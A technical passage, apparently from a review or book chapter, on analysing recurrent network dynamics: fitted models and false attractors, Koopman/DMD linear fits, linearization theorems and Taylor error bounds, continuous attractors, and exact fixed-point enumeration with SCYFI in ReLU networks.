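Neuroscientists also fit recurrent networks to brain recordings and then analyse the fitted networks' fixed points. One can test this practice by replacing the brain with a simulated network, fitting a second network to its activity and comparing the two. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) released the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, which supplies simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks. They later renamed it in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026).

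The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark scores fitted models on how well they reconstruct held-out activity, whether they contain features that the true system lacks, and whether they infer the right inputs. The second criterion matters for fixed-point analysis because a model can reproduce a one-bit memory perfectly and still have an extra fixed point. Versteeg and colleagues note that models with such extra features often reconstruct activity better than models without them, so the model with the best fit may have the wrong dynamics. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton thesis, also compares fixed points and timescales, and reports that models can fit the data without preserving the original timescales.

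In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted their model to a network trained on a four-phase memory task, and it reproduced the network's activity with an R² of 0.94. Plots of the model's fixed points closely resembled the known structure, in which a central point gives way to a ring of points, one for each target direction.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They drove a simulated network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and found that the eigenvalues of the fitted weights tracked the frequency. But the simulated network's recurrent weights never changed, and the fitted model had no input term, so its recurrent weights had to account for a rhythm that came from the input.

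Information about a circuit's wiring can help a fitted model recover the circuit's properties. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. An unconstrained model relied on spurious recurrent dynamics, but a model given only the existence of connections between two groups of neurons, and not their strengths, recovered the pattern of the connections' signs and strengths. Agreement between fitted models is less informative. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), which uses the classic equations for nerve impulses as its known system, reports that adding current branches to the models made the fits more alike but did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics.

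### False attractors from partial observation

Recordings usually cover only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that this alone can create false attractors in models fitted to the data. They simulated a line attractor and a feedforward chain, both of which add up an input over time. In the chain, each stage passes the signal to the next and no activity sustains itself.

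A linear model with five hidden dimensions was fitted to 5% of the neurons in each of the two networks. Both fits were excellent, and both models looked like line attractors. The usual line attractor score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest, and a model that scores above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest.

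In a simple example that can be worked out by hand, each unit in a chain has time constant τ and receives independent noise of equal strength, and only the last unit is observed. Its activity changes slowly because it has accumulated noise from the whole chain. A one-unit model can reproduce this slowness only through self-excitation. With unlimited data, the best fit for a chain of 100 units has a self-excitation weight of about 0.91 and a time constant of 11.3τ. For 1,000 units the time constant is 35.7τ, even though every eigenvalue of the real chain corresponds to a time constant of τ. More data would not help, because the error comes from leaving out the other units.

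Qian and colleagues proved that an approximate line attractor with symmetric connections remains recognizable from a small sample of neurons if it is close enough to a perfect line attractor. False attractors appeared in models fitted to networks with feedforward or other strongly asymmetric connections. Models fitted to nonlinear networks could also acquire extra stable fixed points and cycles, and the cycles appeared with four different fitting methods.

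A false attractor exists in the fitted model but not in the system that produced the data. The same is true of a false attractor in a world model fitted to partial observations of an environment.

### From many networks to one

A fixed-point structure shared by thousands of networks is good evidence of how networks trained the same way usually solve the task. It is a sensible first guess for the next network, but a safety proof concerns the specific network in use, which may belong to the minority. In the interval task, 7% of the networks fell outside the four main types.

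Sharing the common structure doesn't guarantee that two networks share a safety property either. If the weight in the one-unit network is changed from 2 to 1.5, the network still has two attractors and an unstable point at 0 when there is no input, so its graph is the same. But the threshold for a one-step input to flip the bit from positive to negative moves from about −1.92 to about −1.29. An input of −1.5 therefore flips the bit in the changed network, while the original returns to its positive state. A safety property that depends on whether this input flips the bit would hold for one network and fail for the other.

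Small differences can matter in larger networks too. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues approximated the weight matrix of a trained 100-unit integrator by keeping only its largest components. With 60 components, the network's trajectories closely matched the original's for both choices in one context. With 61, the trajectories for both choices ended at the same point, even though the weights were closer to the original's. They traced the failure to a small change in the dynamics near the start of the trial. To rule out such failures, a sound abstraction needs error bounds computed from the weights of the network in use, and recomputed if further training changes them.

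## Prediction tests of fitted linear models

Fixed-point analysis derives its linear models from a network's weights. An analyst can instead record the hidden states of a running network and fit a linear model that predicts each state from the previous one. This does not require finding any fixed points, and the analyst can check the model by comparing its predictions with the states the network visits.

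### The Koopman operator and dynamic mode decomposition

The theory behind these fits deals with functions of the state rather than the state itself. Let F be the update of a network under constant input, and let g be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the activity of one unit. The Koopman operator K turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

(Kg)(h) = g(F(h)).

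The operator K is linear even if F is not, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the sum of the advanced functions. But it acts on a space of functions, which has infinitely many dimensions. In the one-unit network with no input, K turns x into tanh(2x), then into tanh(2 tanh(2x)), and so on, and no function in this sequence is a linear combination of the earlier ones. An eigenfunction is a function that K simply multiplies by a number λ, so its value changes by the same factor at every step.

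Dynamic mode decomposition approximates the operator with a matrix A. The recorded states form the columns of a matrix S, and their successors form the columns of S′ in the same order. The method picks the A that minimizes the total squared difference between S′ and AS, which is A = S′S⁺, where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. The extended version first replaces each state with the values of a chosen list of functions, called a dictionary, and does the same calculation. For a network with inputs, one stacks the inputs below the states in S and fits two matrices at once, which gives the model h(t+1) ≈ Ah(t) + Bu(t).

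Leaving the inputs out of a fit can badly distort the eigenvalues. For example, the linear unit x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has a memory of about 1.4 steps by the formula 1/|ln|λ||. If the input drifts slowly, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, a fit without inputs gives a slope of about 0.966, or a memory of 28 steps, mostly because of the input's own slowness.

### Fits to trained networks

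*A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) proposed dynamic mode decomposition as an alternative to fixed-point analysis. The published version, *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2023), argues that fixed-point analysis applies only near each fixed point, whereas the matrix fitted by dynamic mode decomposition applies everywhere.

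Naiman and Azencot trained a GRU with 256 units to classify film reviews, recorded its states on 64 reviews and fitted a matrix that predicts each state from the previous one, without the inputs. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had absolute values above 0.99. They concluded that the attracting set has more than one dimension, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues had described a single line attractor in their sentiment classifiers. In Naiman and Azencot's interpretation, two of the four slowly decaying eigenvectors seemed to track positive words and the other two negative words, while a faster-decaying one responded to phrases such as "not bad".

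The eigenvalues are weaker evidence than they look. The largest, 0.9999, implies a memory of 10,000 words, but the recordings were only 1,000 steps long. The fit had no constant term, so a nonzero average state could by itself produce an eigenvalue this close to 1. Naiman and Azencot also padded the reviews to 1,000 steps, and fewer than 2% of reviews reach 800 words, so at least a fifth of the steps in a typical recording contained no text. The eigenvalues therefore reflect the words and the padding as well as the network, unlike a Jacobian at zero input, which describes only the network.

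The prediction test applied the matrix to each true state and compared the result with the network's next state. The predicted states led to the same classification as the network's own states for over 99% of reviews. The squared error averaged 0.095 of the state's squared length, so a typical error was about 31% of the state's length. Errors of this size can leave the classification unchanged because the output layer uses only one direction of the state. A model that copied the previous state would probably also agree with the network on most classifications, since one more word rarely changes them. The fit was closer for an LSTM that reconstructs heartbeats, with typical errors of about 7.5% and over 97% agreement on whether a beat was normal.

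Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, included the inputs in their linear model. They trained a two-layer LSTM to forecast a building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from the previous 96. Each layer has 128 units with two state variables per unit, so the matrix A for both layers combined is 512 by 512. They fitted the linear model to states recorded on the test data, then used it to bound how far a disturbance of the input could push the hidden state. The worst-case gain γ of a linear model is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance of any frequency. If the squares of the disturbances add up to at most α², the hidden state moves by at most γα.

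In their experiments, the loss never rose by more than the resulting bound. They also used the linear model to design a corrective feedback signal for the LSTM, which reduced the mean squared error by an average of 75% under one kind of disturbance and 59% under another. However, the proof compares two runs of the linear model and has no term for the difference between that model and the LSTM.

The one-unit network shows how much this missing term can matter. Near the upper stable state, its linear model with input is

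x(t+1) − 0.9575 ≈ 0.166(x(t) − 0.9575) + 0.083u(t).

The worst-case gain is 0.083/(1 − 0.166), or about 0.1, so in the linear model a single pulse of −3 should move the state by at most 0.3. In the real network, it moves the state by 1.75 in one step and flips the bit. An analyst who had recorded the network only under small inputs would fit almost the same linear model and see no sign of this failure.

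### Learning the expansion points with the network

One response is to use many local linear models and learn when to switch between them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo did this in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. Their Jacobian switching linear model has its own state a, and a small auxiliary network E that maps a to an expansion point e = E(a(t)). The next state is

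a(t+1) = e + J(e)(a(t) − e) + B(e)(u(t) − u*),

where J(e) and B(e) are the derivatives of the recurrent network's update with respect to its state and input, and u* is a reference input, usually zero. The local linear models therefore come straight from the network's weights, and only the choice of e is new.

The recurrent network, E and the switching model train together. The training loss is the sum of four terms: the network's task error, the switching model's task error, how far the network's update moves each expansion point, and the distance between the two models' states. The third term pushes the expansion points towards fixed or slow points, and the fourth keeps the two models' states close.

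Smith and colleagues compared the switching model with ordinary linearization around the nearest fixed point on two artificial tasks, a three-bit memory and context-dependent integration. Ordinary linearization had to restart from the true state at every step because its errors built up over longer runs, as they had in the sentiment classifiers. The switching model ran through whole trials without restarting and still had a much lower average error. They also fitted a model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The fitted model used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough.

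Part of the improvement came from changing the network. On the three-bit task, training with the switching model produced eight barely stable fixed points, an arrangement that standard GRUs did not have. When Smith and colleagues started from a GRU that had already learned the task, joint training shifted its fixed points into this arrangement too. On the other two tasks, the fixed points changed little. The method is therefore better suited to building a network that is easy to analyse than to describing one already in use. Building such a network may be more useful for safety, although the training loss penalizes errors only on the trials it covers.

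### Why a linear model loses the bit

Suppose we record the one-unit network with no input, and the recordings contain only its two stable states. The network stays in each state once it is there, so the best linear fit is x(t+1) = x(t), which has zero error on these recordings and on any new recording of the same two states. However, this model makes every state a fixed point. From 0.5, the network moves to 0.76 and then towards 0.9575, but the model stays at 0.5.

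Better sampling doesn't solve the problem, because no slope gives a linear model two separate attractors. For states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best slope is about 1.23, which makes 0 the only fixed point, and every other state diverges to infinity.

A system that looks nonlinear in one set of variables can be linear in another, so a larger dictionary might help. However, Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) proved in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that a system's limit sets can be an obstacle to this. The limit set of a trajectory contains the states that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to as time goes on, such as a fixed point or a cycle. An unstable fixed point also counts, because a trajectory that starts exactly there stays there.

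The theorem applies to a continuous-time system on a path-connected region, meaning that a continuous path within the region joins any two of its states. Each trajectory must stay within a compact (closed and bounded) part of the region, and there must be at most countably many limit sets. Under these conditions, any continuous map that turns the system's trajectories into trajectories of a finite-dimensional linear system sends all the limit sets to the same set. If there are two or more limit sets, the map cannot be one-to-one, and the linear system's state cannot be used to determine which attractor the original system has reached.

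The proof uses the fact that, in a linear system, the basin of each limit set (the starting states that lead to it) is closed. If the map kept some limit sets distinct, these basins would divide the image of the region into countably many disjoint closed pieces. But the image is path-connected, and a theorem of Sierpiński rules out such a division.

For the one-unit network, which runs in discrete time, a simpler argument works. Let g be a continuous eigenfunction, so that g(tanh(2x)) = λg(x). At a fixed point this becomes g(x) = λg(x), so if λ is not 1, g is zero at all three fixed points. If λ is 1, g is constant along every trajectory. Trajectories that start just above 0 end at +0.9575, and those that start just below 0 end at −0.9575, so by continuity g has the same value at all three points. In both cases g is equal at +0.9575 and −0.9575, so its value there cannot be used to tell which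 bit the network has stored.

Several kinds of model escape the theorem:

- **Local models.** A region inside one basin may contain only one limit set. Liu and colleagues give the example dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1. For positive x, the function y = 1/x² − 1 satisfies dy/dt = −2y exactly, but it becomes infinite at the boundary, x = 0.
- **Switching models.** These use a different linear system in each region, so they are not linear overall.
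- **Discontinuous functions.** In the one-unit network with no input, the sign of x never changes. It is therefore an exact eigenfunction with λ = 1 that stores the bit, but it jumps at 0.
- **Models that recompute the dictionary.** Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues (2024), in *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks*, build networks that apply a fitted matrix to a dictionary of randomly sampled units, convert the result back to a state, and evaluate the dictionary again at the next step. The full update is nonlinear, so it can have several attractors, but the matrix's eigenvalues no longer determine its long-term behaviour.

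Systems that break the theorem's other conditions can also have exact linear models. A perfect line attractor has uncountably many fixed points, so the theorem does not rule out an exact linear model of it. This makes sentiment classification a relatively favourable case for a linear fit, unlike the flip-flop. Liu and colleagues also cite a smooth system with two isolated fixed points that has a smooth one-to-one linear embedding, which is possible because some of its trajectories go to infinity.

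### Average errors and worst-case errors

Liu and colleagues extended their result to embeddings learned from data. If a continuous map keeps two limit sets apart, then with a short enough sampling interval and enough well-spread samples, no linear model can fit the map's values perfectly. A linear model can still fit them with a small error, which can be misleading.

The function g(x) = tanh(1000x) is a smooth version of the sign of x. In the one-unit network with no input, a linear model that predicts g never changes has a root-mean-square error of about 0.008 over states spread evenly between −1 and 1. Fewer than 0.3% of those states have an error above 0.01, and a test on 100 random states would include none of them about three times in four. But the error reaches 0.30 close to 0, at the boundary between the basins, where a small error matters most. A steeper function narrows the region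 of large error without lowering this maximum.

If 1,000 independent test states all have errors below some value, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of states from the same source have errors above it. This bound doesn't limit the size of those rare errors, and it doesn't cover states from another source, which a world model may face whenever the agent's policy changes.

Recent theorems go beyond test errors, but they cover different parts of the problem. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (Conradie, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) separates the error from limited or noisy data, the error from numerical computation, and the projection error from using a finite dictionary. Most is known about the error from limited data. *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator* (Fassler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for extended dynamic mode decomposition,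 this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations* (Olguín, Osses and Ramírez, 2025) proves a bound with the same rate for a version that builds its dictionary from the data using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. That bound holds with a chosen probability and extends to average trajectories. More data would not correct the linear fit to the one-unit network, though, because the slope would only get closer to 1.23.

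Conradie and colleagues bound the projection error using the same pairs of states as the fit. For a proposed eigenfunction g and eigenvalue λ, they estimate the root-mean-square difference between g(F(h)) and λg(h), including the part that the dictionary cannot represent, which exposes false eigenvalues. If this difference is ε, the prediction error after n steps is at most of order nε. The estimate assumes that averages over the samples converge to averages over the intended distribution of states. Because ε is an average, it can be small even if the difference is large at a few states. For example, the function tanh(1000x) would pass with ε of about 0.008.

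Bounds that hold at every state need stronger assumptions. *Koopman operator theory* (2026) describes such bounds for kernel methods. These bounds require that the Koopman operator never takes a function out of the space that the kernel defines. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) notes that for the popular Gaussian kernel, the operator is bounded only if the dynamics are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. This condition excludes the one-unit network and nearly every other network that researchers would want to analyse.

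With a suitable kernel, a bound on the one-step error at every state could serve as the disturbance in a sound abstraction, although keeping the error small for all time is a further problem. The samples would have to cover the whole region closely, which is infeasible by brute force in a large network, since a grid with ten values for each of 256 units has 10²⁵⁶ points. But a trained network's update is known exactly, so an analyst can also compute error bounds directly from its weights.

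## Theorems on the error of linearization

Taylor's theorem bounds the error of linearizing a network, and an analyst can compute the bound from the weights. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, the usual justification for linearization, gives no error bound. The Taylor bound covers only a single step near a single point, so slow points, continuous attractors and even some stable fixed points need further arguments.

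### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

In discrete time, the theorem applies to a fixed point h* of a map F with continuous first derivatives. The Jacobian J at h* must be invertible and have no eigenvalue of absolute value 1. There is then a region around h* and a relabelling φ of the states in it, continuous in both directions, such that

φ(F(h)) = Jφ(h).

The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives conditions under which a continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes a network exactly linear near a fixed point. In discrete time, the Jacobian at the fixed point must be invertible and have no eigenvalues of magnitude 1. The continuous-time version instead rules out eigenvalues with a real part of zero. Some trained networks fail these conditions. For example, if h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t)) and the matrix W has low rank, the Jacobian is singular at every state.

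The lecture notes *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* state the result only for "a small open neighborhood" of the fixed point. *The connection between computability of a nonlinear problem and its linearization* (Graça, Zhong and Dumas, 2012) proves that, for differential equations, an algorithm can compute a suitable region and relabelling. The classical proofs do not provide such an algorithm.

Knowing the size of the region would still not bound the error, because the relabelling can distort distances. In the one-unit network with no input, a relabelling around 0 covers every state between the two attractors. It gives the state 0.1 the label 0.1004, and the label doubles at every step. After four steps the label is 1.607, which corresponds to the state 0.854. The ordinary linearization doubles the state itself, so its prediction of 1.6 was about 0.75 too high.

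The distortion can be far worse. *Global linearization without hyperbolicity* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) extends the continuous-time theorem to every attracting fixed point, including those with eigenvalues on the stability boundary. If trajectories exist for all time, the relabelling covers the whole basin. The linear system can always be dy/dt = −y, however quickly or slowly the original system converges. For dx/dt = −x³ with positive x, the label y = e^(−1/(2x²)) satisfies dy/dt = −y exactly. As x falls from 1 to 0.1, y shrinks by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹.

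*A generalized Grobman-Hartman theorem* (2020) proves that, near the fixed point, φ can turn a distance d into at most Cd^θ for some constants C and θ. A differentiable φ would do better and keep small distances roughly in proportion, but it does not always exist. Newhouse (2015), in *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman*, recalls Hartman's example of a saddle,

(x, y, z) → (ax, b(y + εxz), cz),

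with a > b > 1 > c > 0, b = ac and ε ≠ 0. Its only nonlinear term is a single product, yet no differentiable relabelling makes it linear. Newhouse also points out that the original theorem is inadequate for trajectories that leave the neighbourhood and later return, as those of a flip-flop network may do each time a bit switches.

### An error bound from the weights

Let δ be a displacement from the fixed point. The error of the linear prediction after one step is

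e(δ) = F(h* + δ) − h* − Jδ.

If M is the size of the largest second derivative, in any direction, at any point between h* and h* + δ, then Taylor's theorem gives

|e(δ)| ≤ ½M|δ|².

For a tanh layer, F(h) = tanh(Wh + b), the calculation is short. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, in size. Unit i receives the displacement through its row of weights wᵢ, so its error is at most 0.385(wᵢ·δ)². Combining the units gives

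M ≤ 0.77 ρ‖W‖,

where ρ is the length of the longest row and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

Doubling every weight therefore quadruples the bound. How the bound changes with the number of units n depends on how the weights scale. If the weights are independent with variance g²/n, a common starting point for training, ρ is about g and ‖W‖ is about 2g, so the bound on M stays near 1.5g² at any size. If independent weights keep the same typical size as n grows, the bound grows in proportion to n. Displacements are also longer in larger networks, since moving each of 256 units by 0.01 gives a squared distance 256 times that of moving one unit by 0.01.

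For the one-unit network, W = 2 and M is at most 3.08. Near the attractor at 0.9575 the linear term is 0.166|δ|, so the error is certain to stay below 10% of it if

½ × 3.08 × δ² ≤ 0.1 × 0.166|δ|,

which means within about 0.011 of the attractor.

This radius is so small because the global bound of 3.08 comes from states near ±0.33, where the update bends most sharply. At the attractor itself, the second derivative has magnitude only 0.64. One can instead choose an interval around the attractor, bound the second derivative there, and check that the resulting guarantee covers the whole interval. This works up to a radius of 0.044, where the local bound is 0.75. The error reaches 10% at a distance of about 0.049, so the local bound recovers most of the radius that the global bound missed.

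An accuracy of 10% is also more than some proofs need. Even with M = 3.08, the displacement after one step is at most

|δ|(0.166 + 1.54|δ|),

which is smaller than |δ| whenever |δ| is below 0.54. The bound that guaranteed accuracy only within 0.011 therefore also proves that states up to 0.54 away move closer at every step. In a large network, an absolute error bound is usually the better target anyway, because J may shrink some directions almost to nothing, and no error is small relative to a linear term close to zero.

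Bounds for several layers or steps follow from the chain rule. If the first map has slope at most L₁ and second derivative at most M₁, and the second map has bounds L₂ and M₂, then the second derivative of their composition is at most M₂L₁² + L₂M₁. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer-by-layer algorithm of this kind. For ten steps of the one-unit network, whose slope is at most 2, the bound is about 1.6 million. The true maximum is more than half of this, because states on either side of 0 separate very quickly. Between 0.9 and 1, where the slope is at most 0.21, the bound shrinks with each step.

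In other networks, the larger problem is that the bound is loose. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) derives a bound that grows exponentially with depth if every layer's factor is the same number above 1, and adds a condition on the products of these factors that prevents this growth. A recurrent network run for many steps is a deep network that repeats one layer, so its bound could grow in the same way with the number of steps. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a product-of-norms bound for a pretrained attention model was 650 to 2,400 times the largest sampled curvature. Sampling may have missed the true maximum, but a validity radius is inversely proportional to M, so a gap close to this size would make the radius too small to be useful.

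### Drift at slow points

At a slow point, the expansion also has a constant term v, the distance that the state moves in one step. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a state that starts at the slow point has moved

v(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(t−1))

after t steps, according to the linear model. With λ = 0.9 this levels off at 10v, but with λ = 1 it is tv and keeps growing. *Opening the black box* treats the constant as negligible on the time scale of the network's task.

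The linear model can also badly underestimate the drift. At the ghost of the one-unit network with an input of 0.54, the slope is exactly 1, so in the linear model the state moves at a constant v = 0.0036 per step and takes about 200 steps to reach 0. The network takes 24 steps, because the quadratic term the model omits exceeds v once the state is about 0.05 away from the ghost. A safety bound must use the highest speed anywhere the state might go, but the speed at a slow point is the lowest in its neighbourhood.

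### Stable points that amplify disturbances

Eigenvalues describe what eventually happens to a disturbance, which may grow first. Suppose J has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the fixed point is stable. A disturbance of 1 in the second coordinate adds

t × 0.9^(t−1)

to the first after t steps. This reaches 3.87 after nine steps, is still 3.87 after ten, and does not fall below 1 until step 35. Judging by the eigenvalues alone, one would expect 0.35 after ten steps.

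This happens only with non-normal matrices, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The feedforward chains that produced false line attractors in fitted models are an extreme case.

This growth causes two problems for an abstraction. The initial disturbance has to be almost four times smaller than the radius in which the error bound holds, or the state may leave that region before it settles. Small errors also add up to more than one would expect from the eigenvalues alone. A constant error of 0.001 per step in the second coordinate eventually shifts the first by 0.1, ten times the 0.01 one would expect from an eigenvalue of 0.9.

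Changing how distance is measured can hide the growth in proofs of the Hartman–Grobman theorem. *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* uses an "adapted norm", in which the attracting part shrinks at every step. In the example, multiplying the second coordinate by 20 before measuring lengths makes every displacement shrink by at least 5% per step. However, a ball in this norm is 20 times narrower in the second coordinate than in the first. Graça and colleagues keep the ordinary norm and allow for the growth by bounding the attracting part by Ke^(−σt), where the constant K can exceed 1.

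### Continuous attractors and slow manifolds

In a continuous attractor, every state along a line, ring or sheet is a fixed point. The eigenvalue in any direction along the attractor is exactly 1 in discrete time, or 0 in continuous time, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply. Kvalheim and Sontag's extension does not apply either, because a state pushed along the attractor stays there instead of returning. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* acknowledges this gap in the theory but reports that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

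A better starting point is to study the line or ring as a whole. The key condition is normal hyperbolicity, which for an attractor means that nearby states approach the manifold faster than states move along it, by a margin that holds everywhere on it. *Global linearization and fiber bundle structure of invariant manifolds* (2017) proves a linearization theorem for the basins of compact manifolds of this kind.

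Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, begin with a memory made of two rectified units:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁).

All positive states with x₁ + x₂ = 1 are fixed points, with eigenvalue 0 along the line and −2 across it. The difference s = x₁ − x₂ can therefore store any value from −1 to 1. If both connection weights change from −1 to −0.99, the difference obeys ds/dt = −0.01s, and the only remaining fixed point is at s = 0. However, a line at x₁ + x₂ ≈ 1.005 still attracts nearby states, and the stored value takes 100 units of time to shrink by a factor of e. If the weights change to −1.01 instead, s drifts away from 0, and the network has two attractors with an unstable fixed point between them. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that small random changes to the weights leave one fixed point with probability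 ¾ and three with probability ¼.

The general result is Fenichel's theorem. Suppose a smooth system has a compact, normally hyperbolic continuous attractor, and a perturbation of size ε changes the system. If ε is small enough, a manifold of the same shape survives within a distance of order ε. Nearby states still converge to it, and states on it drift along it at a speed of order ε. Ságodi and colleagues use this to explain why the sheet of slow points in the moving-average network survived noise in its weights. The perturbation must be small in its derivatives as well as its values, and piecewise-linear systems such as the two-unit memory need extra conditions. Like the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the result as they state it gives no numerical threshold for ε.

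If the speed on the slow manifold never exceeds V, a state that starts on it can move by at most Vt in time t, which bounds the memory error. In the two-unit memory with weights of −0.99, s changes at a rate of at most 0.01, so a stored value of 1 can lose at most 0.1 in 10 units of time, and it actually loses 0.095. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that a perturbation no larger than V can turn the slow manifold back into a perfect continuous attractor.

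To see whether training produces such manifolds, they trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle. One task was to add up an angular velocity over 256 steps, and the other was to hold a direction through a delay. They trained ten networks of each type at each of three sizes, with noise in the hidden state. They then ran each network for 16 times the length of its task, kept the slowest parts of 1,024 trajectories, and fitted a closed curve through them.

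The networks that had learned the task well usually had a slow ring of alternating attractors and saddles, though some had cycles instead. Over the 256 steps of the velocity task, the average memory error stayed within the bound. On longer runs, the number of attractors mattered more, because the stored angle drifts to the nearest attractor it can reach. Two networks that performed equally well during training could therefore have very different memory errors later.

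These results support the explanation but do not prove it for these networks. The researchers estimated V from sampled points on a fitted curve, so they could have missed a faster stretch between samples. The noise during training also favoured manifolds that attract nearby states. Ságodi and colleagues examined ten-unit networks built by another method, which prescribes fixed points on a ring and the eigenvalues at each one. The state returned to the ring after a disturbance of 0.01 within the ring's plane, but typically moved away after a disturbance of only 0.00001 out of the plane. Attraction at a few fixed points therefore did not guarantee attraction along the whole ring.

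If a maximum speed were proved, the bound would be useful for a world model that runs for only a few steps at a time. Over DreamerV3's 16-step training horizon, a memory on such a manifold could move by at most 16 times the largest change per step if the input stayed constant.

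## Exact enumeration of fixed points in piecewise-linear networks

Linearization error comes from curvature in a network's update, which piecewise-linear networks lack. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs max(0, x), whose graph is two straight lines that meet at 0. In a recurrent network of ReLU units, the state space splits into regions according to which units have positive input. Within each region the update is affine (linear plus a constant), so the linear approximation at any state in the region is the network's true update. The approximation becomes wrong only when the state crosses into another region.

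### One linear equation per region

Papers on these networks usually write z for the hidden state and h for a constant bias. The standard form is

z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W couples the units, and the maximum applies to each unit separately. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Within a region, max(0, z) equals Dz, so a fixed point there must satisfy

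(I − A − WD)z = h.

If the matrix on the left is invertible, this equation has one solution, which is the region's only candidate for a fixed point. The candidate is a fixed point of the network if it lies in the region, meaning that its signs match D. Otherwise, *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) calls it a virtual fixed point. The matrix is singular exactly when A + WD has an eigenvalue of 1. In that case, the region contains either no fixed points or, typically, a continuous set of them, such as a piece of a line attractor.

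A network with one unit has two regions:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) + h.

For negative z, the slope is 0.5 and the candidate fixed point is 2h. For positive z, the slope is 1.5 and the candidate is −2h. With h = −0.1, the candidates are −0.2 and 0.2, and each lies in its own region. The fixed point at −0.2 is stable and the one at 0.2 is unstable, so states below 0.2 converge to −0.2 and states above 0.2 grow without limit. With h = +0.1, the negative region's candidate is 0.2 and the positive region's is −0.2. Both are virtual because they lie outside their regions, so the network has no fixed point and every state eventually grows without limit.

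With h = 0.0001, the state 0 moves by only 0.0001 in one step. Half its squared change is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a numerical search with a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ would accept it as a fixed point. Solving the two equations shows that no fixed point exists.

The formulas also show how far the network can change before a fixed point disappears. As h rises to 0, the two fixed points meet at the boundary between the regions and vanish in a border-collision bifurcation. If h stays at −0.1 and the slope for negative z rises from 0.5 towards 1, the stable point moves off to minus infinity, reaching −10 at a slope of 0.99. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient of the training loss becomes infinite when this happens. In a network they trained on recordings of a neuron, such an event suddenly sent the simulated voltage towards minus infinity. A constant input only adds to h, so the formulas also give the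 exact range of such inputs for which each fixed point exists.

### The SCYFI search

The most reliable way to find every fixed point is to solve the fixed-point equation in every region. With P ReLU units there are up to 2^P regions, which is 1,024 for 10 units, about a million for 20 and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. Finding cycles is harder because a cycle of length k passes through a sequence of k regions, which gives up to 2^(Pk) sequences to check.

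Eisenmann and colleagues designed an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points) to avoid most of this work. It looks for fixed points first, then for cycles of length 2, 3 and so on, up to a chosen maximum. For each length k, it proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a sequence of k regions at random.
2. Assume that the cycle passes through these regions in order, and solve the resulting linear equation for its points.
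3. Find the regions in which these points actually lie.
4. If they match the assumed regions, and the cycle is neither already on the list nor a repetition of a shorter one, add it to the list.
5. If not, take the regions from step 3 as the next guess and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of guesses, start again from a new random sequence. Stop after a set number of restarts.

Step 5 makes the search fast by using each wrong candidate to choose the next region to try. However, the search can repeat the same regions. In the one-unit example with h = +0.1, the negative region's candidate lies in the positive region, whose candidate lies in the negative region, so the search alternates between the two until it reaches the limit on guesses.

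Eisenmann and colleagues measured search effort by the number of regions, or sequences of regions, tried rather than by running time. In networks with two units, the number of sequences tried before finding a cycle grew about linearly with the cycle's length k, whereas the number of possible sequences grows as 4^k. In larger networks, they counted the regions tried before the search reached one particular fixed point. This count grew roughly with the square of the number of units when the weights were of a size typical for trained networks, and far more slowly when the weights were smaller.

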